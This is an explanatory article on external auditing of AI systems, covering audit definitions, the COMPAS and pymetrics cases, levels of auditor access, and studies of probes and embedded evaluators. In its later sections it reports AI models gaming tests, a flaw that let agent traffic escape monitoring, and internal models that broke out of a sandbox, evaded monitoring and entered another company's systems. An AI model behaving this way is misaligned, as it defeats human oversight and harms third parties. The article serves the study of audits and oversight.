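# External auditing platforms for AI systems and datasets

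## What is an external AI audit, and what does an auditing platform do?

In an external AI audit, someone who neither built nor deploys an AI system examines it, or a dataset behind it, and judges the findings against stated criteria. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard or the developer's own promises. Outsiders have audited hiring software, criminal risk scores and facial recognition, and more recently general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An auditing platform is the shared technical and institutional setup through which auditors get access, run tests, record evidence and publish their findings. Few audits so far have had a platform that does all of this. When the leading developers give outsiders access to non-public material, they typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*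 (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026).

Most of these systems rely on a model that a computer has fitted to examples, called training data. Fitting sets the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. As the model processes an input, it also produces intermediate numbers called activations, which researchers can sometimes interpret. Outsiders usually can't see the weights or activations. They use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send another a request and get back an answer. The company running the model may also keep logs of what users asked, which version answered and what it returned. An auditor might want any of this information, and access ranges from sending inputs and reading outputs ("black-box") to inspecting the weights ("white-box").

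### What sets an audit apart

An evaluation is any test or measurement of a system. An audit may use dozens of evaluations, but someone must then judge whether the results meet a standard fixed beforehand. Suppose an evaluation shows that a model complies with 3% of dangerous requests. An auditor would check whether that rate breaks the developer's published policy and whether the developer ran the test as described.

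*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, organisation or system, often by people who adopt an attacker's methods. Red-teaming usually has no pass mark, and whether it finds flaws depends a good deal on the testers' skill.

A certificate is a statement that a product meets a standard, and an audit often supplies the evidence for it. Certification and auditing can overlap. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts LEED certification, the US Green Building Council's scheme for buildings, among its models for external audits. But developers keep changing AI systems much more than buildings change, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

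A company's internal reviewers can use the same tests as an outside auditor, and they know the system better. The weakness of internal review is that the company also decides whether anybody hears the results. For example, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Outsider Oversight* that Google dismissed researchers from its own AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models.

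### Who counts as an outsider

Raji and colleagues set out the usual convention, in which a company that audits its own product conducts a first-party audit. A second-party audit is conducted by the other party to a contract. For example, a police department buying facial recognition software might test it for bias, or hire someone to do so. A third-party audit is conducted by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose.

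The terminology becomes confusing when a company pays independent people to do the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) and *AI auditing* (2024) all group outsiders by whether they have a contract with the company, but name the groups differently.

| Work | Outsider under contract to the company | Outsider with no contract |
|---|---|---|
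| Raji and colleagues | Third-party audit, if independent | External oversight, not conventionally an audit |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | External auditor | Third-party auditor |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | Second-party audit | Third-party audit |
| *AI auditing* | Internal auditor | External auditor |

An "external auditor" in a news story could be a consultant paid by the company or a journalist the company is trying to stop. The term, used broadly, covers both if they are independent of the system's developer and deployer, and it doesn't specify who pays them.

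A hired auditor has inside access, but the company often has a say in which questions the auditor asks. An uninvited auditor can choose the target and publish freely, but has to rely on evidence that outsiders can gather. Uninvited auditors also face legal risks. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying how Facebook delivers advertisements received a cease-and-desist order, that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs.

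### COMPAS, and the 2020 proposal

ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, published the best-known uninvited audit in May 2016. The audit examined COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The scores are based on 137 questions, none of them about race. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported that the software's errors differed between black and white defendants.

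ProPublica could get COMPAS scores without Northpointe's permission because Florida has strong open-records laws. The Broward County sheriff's office gave it two years of scores, covering 18,610 people. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial, matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. To compare errors, they used 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

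Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had received a warning score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants: 48% of white reoffenders had a low score, compared with 28% of black reoffenders. Northpointe rejected the analysis, and Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a rejoinder to it, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

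A defender of the score can in fact start from ProPublica's own tables. Of the black defendants with a warning score, 63% went on to reoffend, and of the white defendants, 59%, so a warning meant roughly the same thing for both groups. The two sets of figures are compatible because the groups reoffended at different rates, about 51% and 39% in this sample. The following holds for any such score:

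false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of warnings that prove right, and m is the share of reoffenders the score misses. If p differs between two groups but v is the same, the false positive rate and the miss rate cannot both be equal across the groups, unless every warning proves right. Someone has to choose which of these measures should be equal, and more data cannot settle that choice, so the definition of an audit includes stated criteria.

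Working from outside also had drawbacks. The reporters checked a random sample of 400 name matches and found that 3.75% were wrong. They could show that the formula's errors fell unevenly, but not why. Northpointe gave them the basics of the formula the day before publication but withheld the specific calculations, which it called proprietary.

By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders often lacked the means to tell whether anyone followed them. That year, Brundage and 58 co-authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. Third-party auditors with privileged and secure access would check whether those claims were accurate. The paper suggested several possible auditors: a body with government-backed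 powers to impose sanctions, government agencies working among themselves, private expert organisations, or the developer's own staff with some of the results made public.

The recommendation was only that a coalition set up a task force to research how to conduct and fund such audits, since nobody had yet established techniques for them. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) by Avin, Belfield and colleagues, a shorter version published in *Science*, describes the basic mechanism, in which the auditor sees restricted information and then either vouches for a claim or releases the information in anonymised or aggregate form.

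In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, partly to confirm that a promised slowdown in development was happening. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

### The access problem

The developer being audited controls the evidence. It holds the weights, the training data and the logs, employs the people who understand them, and usually decides which of these an auditor may see. Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 audit systems in other industries, from organic food labels to nursing homes, and found that every one had some mechanism for obtaining confidential information. Outside oversight of AI mostly lacked such a mechanism.

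Developers have good reasons to withhold some information from auditors. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards. Logs can contain users' private conversations, and details of the training method are trade secrets. Yuan and Wang (2025) point out in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* that giving sensitive data to an auditor creates another place it can be stolen from, and that even published totals can expose individuals when combined with other data.

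Developers can also use the same reasons as an excuse. Brundage and colleagues granted in 2020 that developers' concerns were justifiable, but saw a problem in the incentive those concerns create to evade scrutiny. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company that refuses access is protecting a trade secret or hiding a dangerous flaw, because it would give much the same explanation in either case.

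Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors need access to people above all. If the company chooses the auditor, sets the scope and controls access, and the findings have few consequences, the audit may be what Raji and colleagues call "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party audit. They favour an oversight board for auditors.

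### The five jobs of a platform

A platform is meant to resolve this standoff. It has to grant access, run the tests, authenticate what the auditor is testing, record the evidence, and publish under rules that both sides agreed to beforehand. A study of one hiring vendor shows what each job involves and what happens when the two sides rely on a contract instead of a platform.

The vendor, pymetrics, screened job applicants for large employers by having them play online games. For each employer's position, it trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. Applications that scored above 0.5 got a recommendation, and the rest, 41.8% on average, were unlikely to get any further. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined the results as independent academics, using the US Equal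 Employment Opportunity Commission's discrimination standard. Their study is an external audit in the broad sense, but the definition in *AI auditing* would make them internal auditors because they signed a data agreement.

The agreement granted access to records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. In return, the university had to keep the data on encrypted devices and restrict it to team members who needed it, and could not try to identify anyone or share the data without consent. The researchers relied on pymetrics to run the models. To learn how people would have fared if they had applied everywhere, they drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run 495 models on them.

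Bommasani and colleagues used the "four-fifths rule", which compares the rate at which a model recommends one group with the rate for the most favoured group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the gap is also statistically significant. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But the rule applies to individual jobs. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the totals could still look fair. So they tested each position separately, leaving out those with too few applicants who had stated their race, and found adverse impact on black applicants in 10.62% of positions. Those positions had received 25.87% of all applications from black applicants.

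An earlier audit of the same company had a different result. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes that audit, which pymetrics funded, and four pymetrics employees were among the paper's co-authors. According to *Algorithm Audits*, the auditors' own account, the main question in 2020 was whether the source code applied the four-fifths rule as the company's documentation described. The company passed, subject to stated limitations, as *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) recounts. Both results can be correct, because code may enforce the rule on the data available in training while the finished model still fails to meet it with actual applicants.

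The 2026 study had the least evidence on authentication. Its figures depend on pymetrics having sent complete and unaltered records from the models that employers used. The researchers had to remove test models that had never assessed a real applicant. They found 42 models in use at more than one employer, but they could recognise a shared model only by its ID, and the same model might have had several IDs. The rerun produced results for only 939 of its 1,000 applicants because the company had changed its infrastructure over the years. None of this suggests bad faith. A platform could identify each model by taking a digital fingerprint of its file on the day it went into service. It could also rerun a sample of old applications and compare the scores with the records, since these models always give the same score for the same gameplay.

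The agreement required a list of everyone with access to the data and a log of their access. Such a log shows who opened the files, but not which tests they ran or what they found. The university also had to delete the data within 24 hours of the agreement's end. Access ran until 31 December 2025, and the paper appeared at a conference the following June. Deletion protects the applicants, but anyone who wants to recheck the numbers would need the company's cooperation again. A platform that kept the data sealed and recorded the queries could let a second auditor repeat the work without receiving a copy of the data.

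The rules on publication were the strongest part of the deal. The company had 30 days to review a draft and could demand the removal of its confidential information, and it could ask for up to 30 more days if it needed to file a patent. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem immediately and have the paper describe its efforts. It could not edit or veto the research. HireVue, another hiring vendor, placed much tighter restrictions on the audit it commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue controlled the scope, released the results through its own public relations channels, and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading them.

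## How much access does an auditor need?

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. The academics who studied pymetrics received records of more than four million applications, while the company kept the models and ran them on request. This access was enough to compare recommendation rates, as long as the records were genuine, but not to determine why a model favoured one group. Nor could an auditor determine from records of ordinary use whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon after that person had removed its safeguards. Much of the current argument is about what access developers should grant by default.

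### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from security and software testing. It adds "outside-the-box" for information an auditor can get about how the system was built and deployed.

With black-box access, the auditor writes inputs and reads outputs. The auditor can then run a standard set of test questions, try attacks (inputs designed to make the system fail), and have a program vary those attacks until one works. Auditors can also develop an attack on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then try it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way, so some black-box testing already depends on white-box access to a different model.

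Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, most commonly probabilities. Before a language model produces each word or word fragment, it assigns a probability to every candidate. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request, but the first word of the refusal had a probability of only 60%. The auditor learns from one query that other answers were likely, while a black-box tester would need many queries to find this out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that these probabilities can also reveal a model's size and architecture.

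White-box access gives an auditor a model's weights and activations, and with them the gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input, or in each weight, would change the output. An auditor looking for a prompt that breaks the model can use gradients to calculate which changes bring it closer to failing, instead of relying on trial and error as a black-box tester must. This is harder with text than with images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found workarounds, some of which produce apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to type. The auditor can also alter the activations directly, which sometimes exposes faults that are difficult to trigger from outside.

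An auditor can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples, to look for abilities that the developer has tried to suppress. Several research groups have almost entirely undone a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. If a dangerous ability comes back this easily, the safety training only hid it. Someone who stole the weights could also restore it, as could a customer allowed to fine-tune the model.

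White-box access can also give an auditor evidence that a fault is absent. Black-box tests can prove that a fault exists, but passing them is weak evidence about inputs nobody tried. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user's views. An auditor could pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but this would only cover those conversations. If nothing in the model's activations distinguished the two users, that would be stronger evidence, because the model would have no basis for treating them differently. The tools for reading activations are still imperfect, though, so an auditor may miss a difference that exists.

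Facebook's news feed shows why an auditor might want outside-the-box access. Around 2017, a formula that ranked posts gave a "reaction", such as the angry face, five times the weight of a like. The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, and the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, describes this case and suggests that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify its choice. An outsider studying people's feeds could have noticed a lot of angry posts, but would have struggled to trace them to that weighting.

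| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error, attacks copied from open models |
| Grey-box | Some internal quantities, such as word probabilities | Attacks guided by probabilities, finer estimates of how likely a response is |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | Gradient-based attacks, altered activations, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
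| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents, internal test results, help from staff | Review of methods and data, tests aimed at what the developer left out |

Auditors can do white-box testing without receiving a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any process they like on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. They say this allows every test that full white-box access allows. The section on structured access covers whether such interfaces can be both flexible and secure.

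Researchers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box if the auditor supplies only the data, and white-box if the auditor can also change the training objective. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call it "light-grey". The term "grey-box access" therefore doesn't tell readers whether an auditor fine-tuned the model or only saw some probabilities, so an audit report needs to list what the auditor could do.

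### Versions, time and background information

Two auditors with the same black-box access can have very different chances of finding anything. If one of them has only the public product, a failure to answer a question about pathogens could mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that it is refusing to give it. Charnock and colleagues list several things a developer can provide to settle such questions without opening up the model's internals:

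- a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests
- a switch that turns off the separate filters screening inputs and outputs
- checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at various points during training
- the raw reasoning text that many models write before they answer

Reasoning text can help an auditor tell whether a model failed at a task or held back. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite.

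Auditors also need enough time. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat the ones that failed. But a longer period ties up the developer's staff and can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the evaluators will have tested a different one.

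An auditor also needs background information to interpret the results. Charnock and colleagues divide this information into training data, deployment settings, the developer's own evaluations and its safety measures, and describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure for each. For the developer's own evaluations, the minimum is an assertion without evidence, which is easy for the company to make but which the auditor cannot check. For example, OpenAI confirmed to the evaluation organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Comprehensive disclosure would include the full evaluation reports and red-teaming transcripts, which an auditor could check for mistakes.

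Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

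They believe the levels match three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The Code does not specify what any of these means for access, so the match is their interpretation.

Talks with staff get little attention in this literature. Casper and colleagues count technical help from the developer as outside-the-box access. They note that the code and settings for fine-tuning a model often take weeks or months of testing to develop, so an auditor who has a week will need to get them from the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company appoint a liaison, mainly to reduce the burden on other staff. Neither paper measures how much an hour with an engineer helps an auditor, although Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, thought access to people mattered most.

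### How many queries?

The number of queries an auditor can send limits what an audit can establish, even for a simple question. Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, and an auditor who doesn't know this wants to estimate the gap to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the auditor draws applicants at random, the number needed from each group is

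n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence. With these figures, n = 3.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.0025, or about 750 queries per group and 1,500 in total. With only 100 queries per group, the margin would be nearly 14 points, and the auditor could not distinguish a real 10-point gap from no gap. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many queries, about 3,000 per group. An auditor who wants to compare combinations of race and sex, such as black women and white men, needs a full sample for each combination.

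These numbers are practical for most software. They become a problem when the developer caps the number of queries, as companies commonly do for ordinary customers, or when the fault is rare. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one request in 10,000, an auditor would need about 30,000 random requests with no failures. That result would apply only to requests like those in the sample, which may not include the ones an attacker would choose.

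### Where the two sides disagree

Casper and colleagues think black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur call it the necessary minimum. These positions are compatible as stated. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box access is not always sufficient, and that it does not reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues accept that deeper access can increase the risk of leaks, and they propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against it.

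Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the developer's other choices. These models can differ in accuracy, fairness or almost any other respect, so an auditor who has only the data or the training code cannot tell how the trained model behaves and has to test it. Black-box access reveals less about trade secrets than any other way of testing the model. It also allows one standard audit to cover many systems and to keep working after the developer redesigns the model.

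To decide when an auditor needs more, Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test:

1. State the requirement as something measurable, for example that approval rates for two groups differ by no more than 5 points.
2. Decide what to presume in the absence of evidence, compliance or violation.
3. Decide how often the auditor may wrongly reject that presumption.
4. State the assumptions that connect the evidence to the requirement, for example that the test applicants resemble real ones.
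5. Work out whether the evidence on offer could overturn the presumption if it were false. If it couldn't, the auditor needs more evidence, which may mean more access.

Cen and Alur apply this to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law concerns the rates at which a tool selects different groups, and an auditor can estimate those rates from the tool's outputs. If the auditor has a realistic set of applicants, they see no clear need for more than black-box access.

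Step 2 has the largest practical consequences. If the auditor presumes compliance, a company gains by handing over as little as possible, because the auditor needs enough evidence to overturn that presumption. If the auditor presumes a violation, the company has to supply enough evidence to clear itself, and might offer access it would otherwise have refused.

Cen and Alur's rule works well when the requirement can be written as a rate or an average. But many safety requirements concern the worst case, for example that no prompt should get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Cen and Alur's first example of a requirement, a cap on the largest loss over a set of inputs, is of this type. When the set is as large as the set of possible prompts, no realistic number of queries can show that the cap holds without further assumptions. An auditor who applied the rule to such a requirement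 would end up asking for much of what Casper and colleagues want.

Researchers disagree over how far to standardise audits. Cen and Alur say that full access to the development process is often unnecessary, since an audit procedure that works at scale cannot be tailored to each system. Casper and colleagues want auditors to tailor their tests, and recommend deeper access whenever the public wants more scrutiny. They also fear that a weak default will persist. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, and argue that a poor audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in the system.

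The other disagreement is about whether an auditor can trust the outputs. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, whereas human recruiters could easily give an auditor false answers about whom they would hire. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues are more convincing here, and Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation as a problem that still needs work.

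Tlaie and Farrell go further than Casper and colleagues, describing most black-box evaluation as "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". That description is unfair to tests that measure what a model does, such as whether it completes a cyberattack. More usefully, they point out that several methods for studying a model's internals need information from only one layer at a time, so an auditor could learn a lot without seeing the whole model.

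### Measuring what access is worth

Until recently the debate relied mostly on argument and on examples from different fields. In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far access improves an audit, and how far more data or computing power can make up for a lack of it. Cen is the same researcher who wrote the 2024 paper with Alur. The method has seven steps:

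1. Choose what the audit should measure, such as the gap in approval rates between two groups.
2. Choose a score for how well an auditor measures it, such as the average error of the estimate.
3. Build a stand-in for the auditor. This is a "probe", a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can obtain from the model and returns a verdict.
4. List the auditor's resources and the amounts of each to try.
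5. Train and score the probe at every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a bad design doesn't look like a lack of resources.
7. Connect the combinations that score equally well, the way a contour line on a map connects points of equal height.

If a contour line runs from "much access, little data" to "little access, much data", the auditor can trade one for the other. The exercise is for researchers who want to inform the rules beforehand, since a real auditor wouldn't have the correct answers and every level of access that it requires. The scores are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve, because someone with a better method than these probes might do more with the same resources.

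Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's data, compute and access. Data was the number of queries or transcripts, compute was the size of the probe, and access was how far back into the network the auditor could see. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the ones between input and output are called hidden layers. The auditor first saw only the model's final answer. It then also received the raw score or word probabilities behind that answer, followed by the activations of the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

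**Estimating a fairness gap.** For the first task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier made a yes-or-no prediction from five inputs, including group membership. The researchers rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training to produce models with a wide range of gaps. The probe then had to estimate the gap for unseen models, using between 4 and 100 queries.

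More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, at least for probes of a reasonable size. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, which already contain what the auditor needs. The benefit from computing power may be partly an artefact of using a neural network to estimate the gap, since subtracting one approval rate from another takes hardly any computation.

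**Detecting manipulation.** The second task was to detect when a dishonest developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task. To make the deception hard to spot, they chose a substitute input that resembled the original and reversed the model's prediction but kept its confidence about the same.

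They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 means it always ranks the pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The share of verdicts that are right depends on where the auditor sets the threshold for raising an alarm and on how common manipulation is, so an AUROC of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of verdicts are right.

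When the probe received only predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had. A prediction alone, such as "yes", carries no information about the input that produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer then raised it by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first by 0.05. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps information that later layers lose. With all these additions, the average was still only about 0.7, but it includes probes trained on a single query per model. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

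The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers substituted the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the model's confidence in its answer was very low, and the raw score alone was enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly. A more determined developer could presumably also invent activations, which the experiment did not cover. Still, the finding undercuts the 2024 claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful, because an auditor who sees only predictions has to trust the developer to have run the right input.

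**Detecting lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of weights). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model follows the instruction to deceive and answers incorrectly about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

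| What the probe received | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Averaged over the four models, the largest probe did slightly better with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, did about as well as the neural network in almost every case.

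So a developer could give an auditor most of the benefit on this task by opening a single layer, which fits Tlaie and Farrell's point. But the averages hide differences between models. With the second-smallest of the five probe sizes and 3,000 transcripts, the text alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 for Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which deeper layers kept helping, and more data could make up for lacking access to hidden layers. An access rule calibrated on Gemma would give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

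The high scores did not carry over to unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues took the probes with the most data and full access and tested them on three other situations, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has stated a harmful purpose, gives such a user a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions, or misdescribes its own character. The average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the deliberately changed answers it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, about the same as guessing. More training data often lowered the scores.

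A likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. The probes never received that instruction as text, but it was in the models' input and would have affected the models' activations. The loss for Llama was smallest where the hidden instructions can also include one to lie. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, because nobody will have labelled examples of the lies that matter most.

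Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify a combination of access, data and compute for each audit objective. Their evidence for this is good but limited: the most useful resource clearly differed between the tasks. It also counts against basing access on a model's capability, as Charnock and colleagues' levels mostly do. A black-box audit might be enough to check a very capable model for hiring bias, while inspecting the layers of a small model might be necessary to rule out manipulation.

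This evidence is limited, though. Two of the three tasks involved tiny classifiers on artificial data, and the third covered one type of fault in four language models, using benchmark transcripts. The researchers fixed the queries beforehand, whereas a good auditor follows up on suspicious answers. They varied only how much of the network an auditor could read, and did not test gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning or access to training data, which are central to Casper and colleagues' case.

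In all three tasks, the probe was trained on labelled examples of the fault it had to find, but real auditors often don't know what they are looking for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a game in which four teams investigated a model trained to have a hidden objective. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth team had only API access and did not uncover it.

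The game supports Casper and colleagues' position on open-ended searches, although the results also depend on each team's skill. It does not show whether access to the weights or to the training data explained the successes, because all three successful teams had both. Knowing this would help platform designers, since a developer that fears the theft of its weights might be more willing to let auditors search its data.

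## What access have outside auditors been given in practice?

Until 2026, outside evaluators of the leading models mostly had the shallowest kind of access, an API connection to a nearly finished model, and only a short time to test it before release. OpenAI says it began supporting independent tests of early checkpoints with the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods, plan laboratory experiments, carry out cyberattacks or deceive the people overseeing it.

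Outside auditors often had little time for testing. METR, a non-profit evaluator, said it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than earlier models such as o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour. METR also warned that testing a model's capabilities before release was not enough to manage the risks.

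Even with more time, auditors testing only the final checkpoint would have missed a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Companies use their models internally long before release, so a dangerous model could do damage before any outsider sees it. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

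### The first visits

METR made the first attempt to deal with this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code.) The staff member found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which changing a single setting in an agent's environment made the system misclassify the agent's traffic, so that Anthropic was much less likely to monitor it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

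API testing could not have found that flaw, because it was in the software around the model. The case is a good argument for giving evaluators internal access, although it comes from one person's visit to one part of one company.

The second visit followed an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing internal models when they exploited a vulnerability in their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, evaded OpenAI's monitoring, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the models' behaviour. This was the only outside investigation, and Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried it out in six days.

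The researchers could address only seven questions, agreed with OpenAI beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Charnock and colleagues add that the researchers had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The three researchers also had far more material than they could read, so they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

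The ban on querying the model is probably the most serious of these limits. A transcript records what an agent did on one occasion. An investigator has to run the model under changed conditions to find out how often the agent would do the same thing again, or whether a clearer instruction would have stopped it. The investigators also depended on OpenAI to choose and prepare the records they read, because they had no direct access to the infrastructure data.

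Being on site still helped. The investigators could ask how OpenAI had compiled the datasets they were analysing, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had gaps. Outsiders can also make such requests by email, but Charnock and colleagues expect this to be easier on site, especially when the material is sensitive.

### What the companies promised

In September 2026, the heads of both companies promised much more than this. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the full pledge from Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators embedded in each leading AI company would have "ongoing, employee-like access", which Amodei committed Anthropic to granting immediately. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. They would also help assess alignment (whether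 a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) and examine the training process as well as the finished model.

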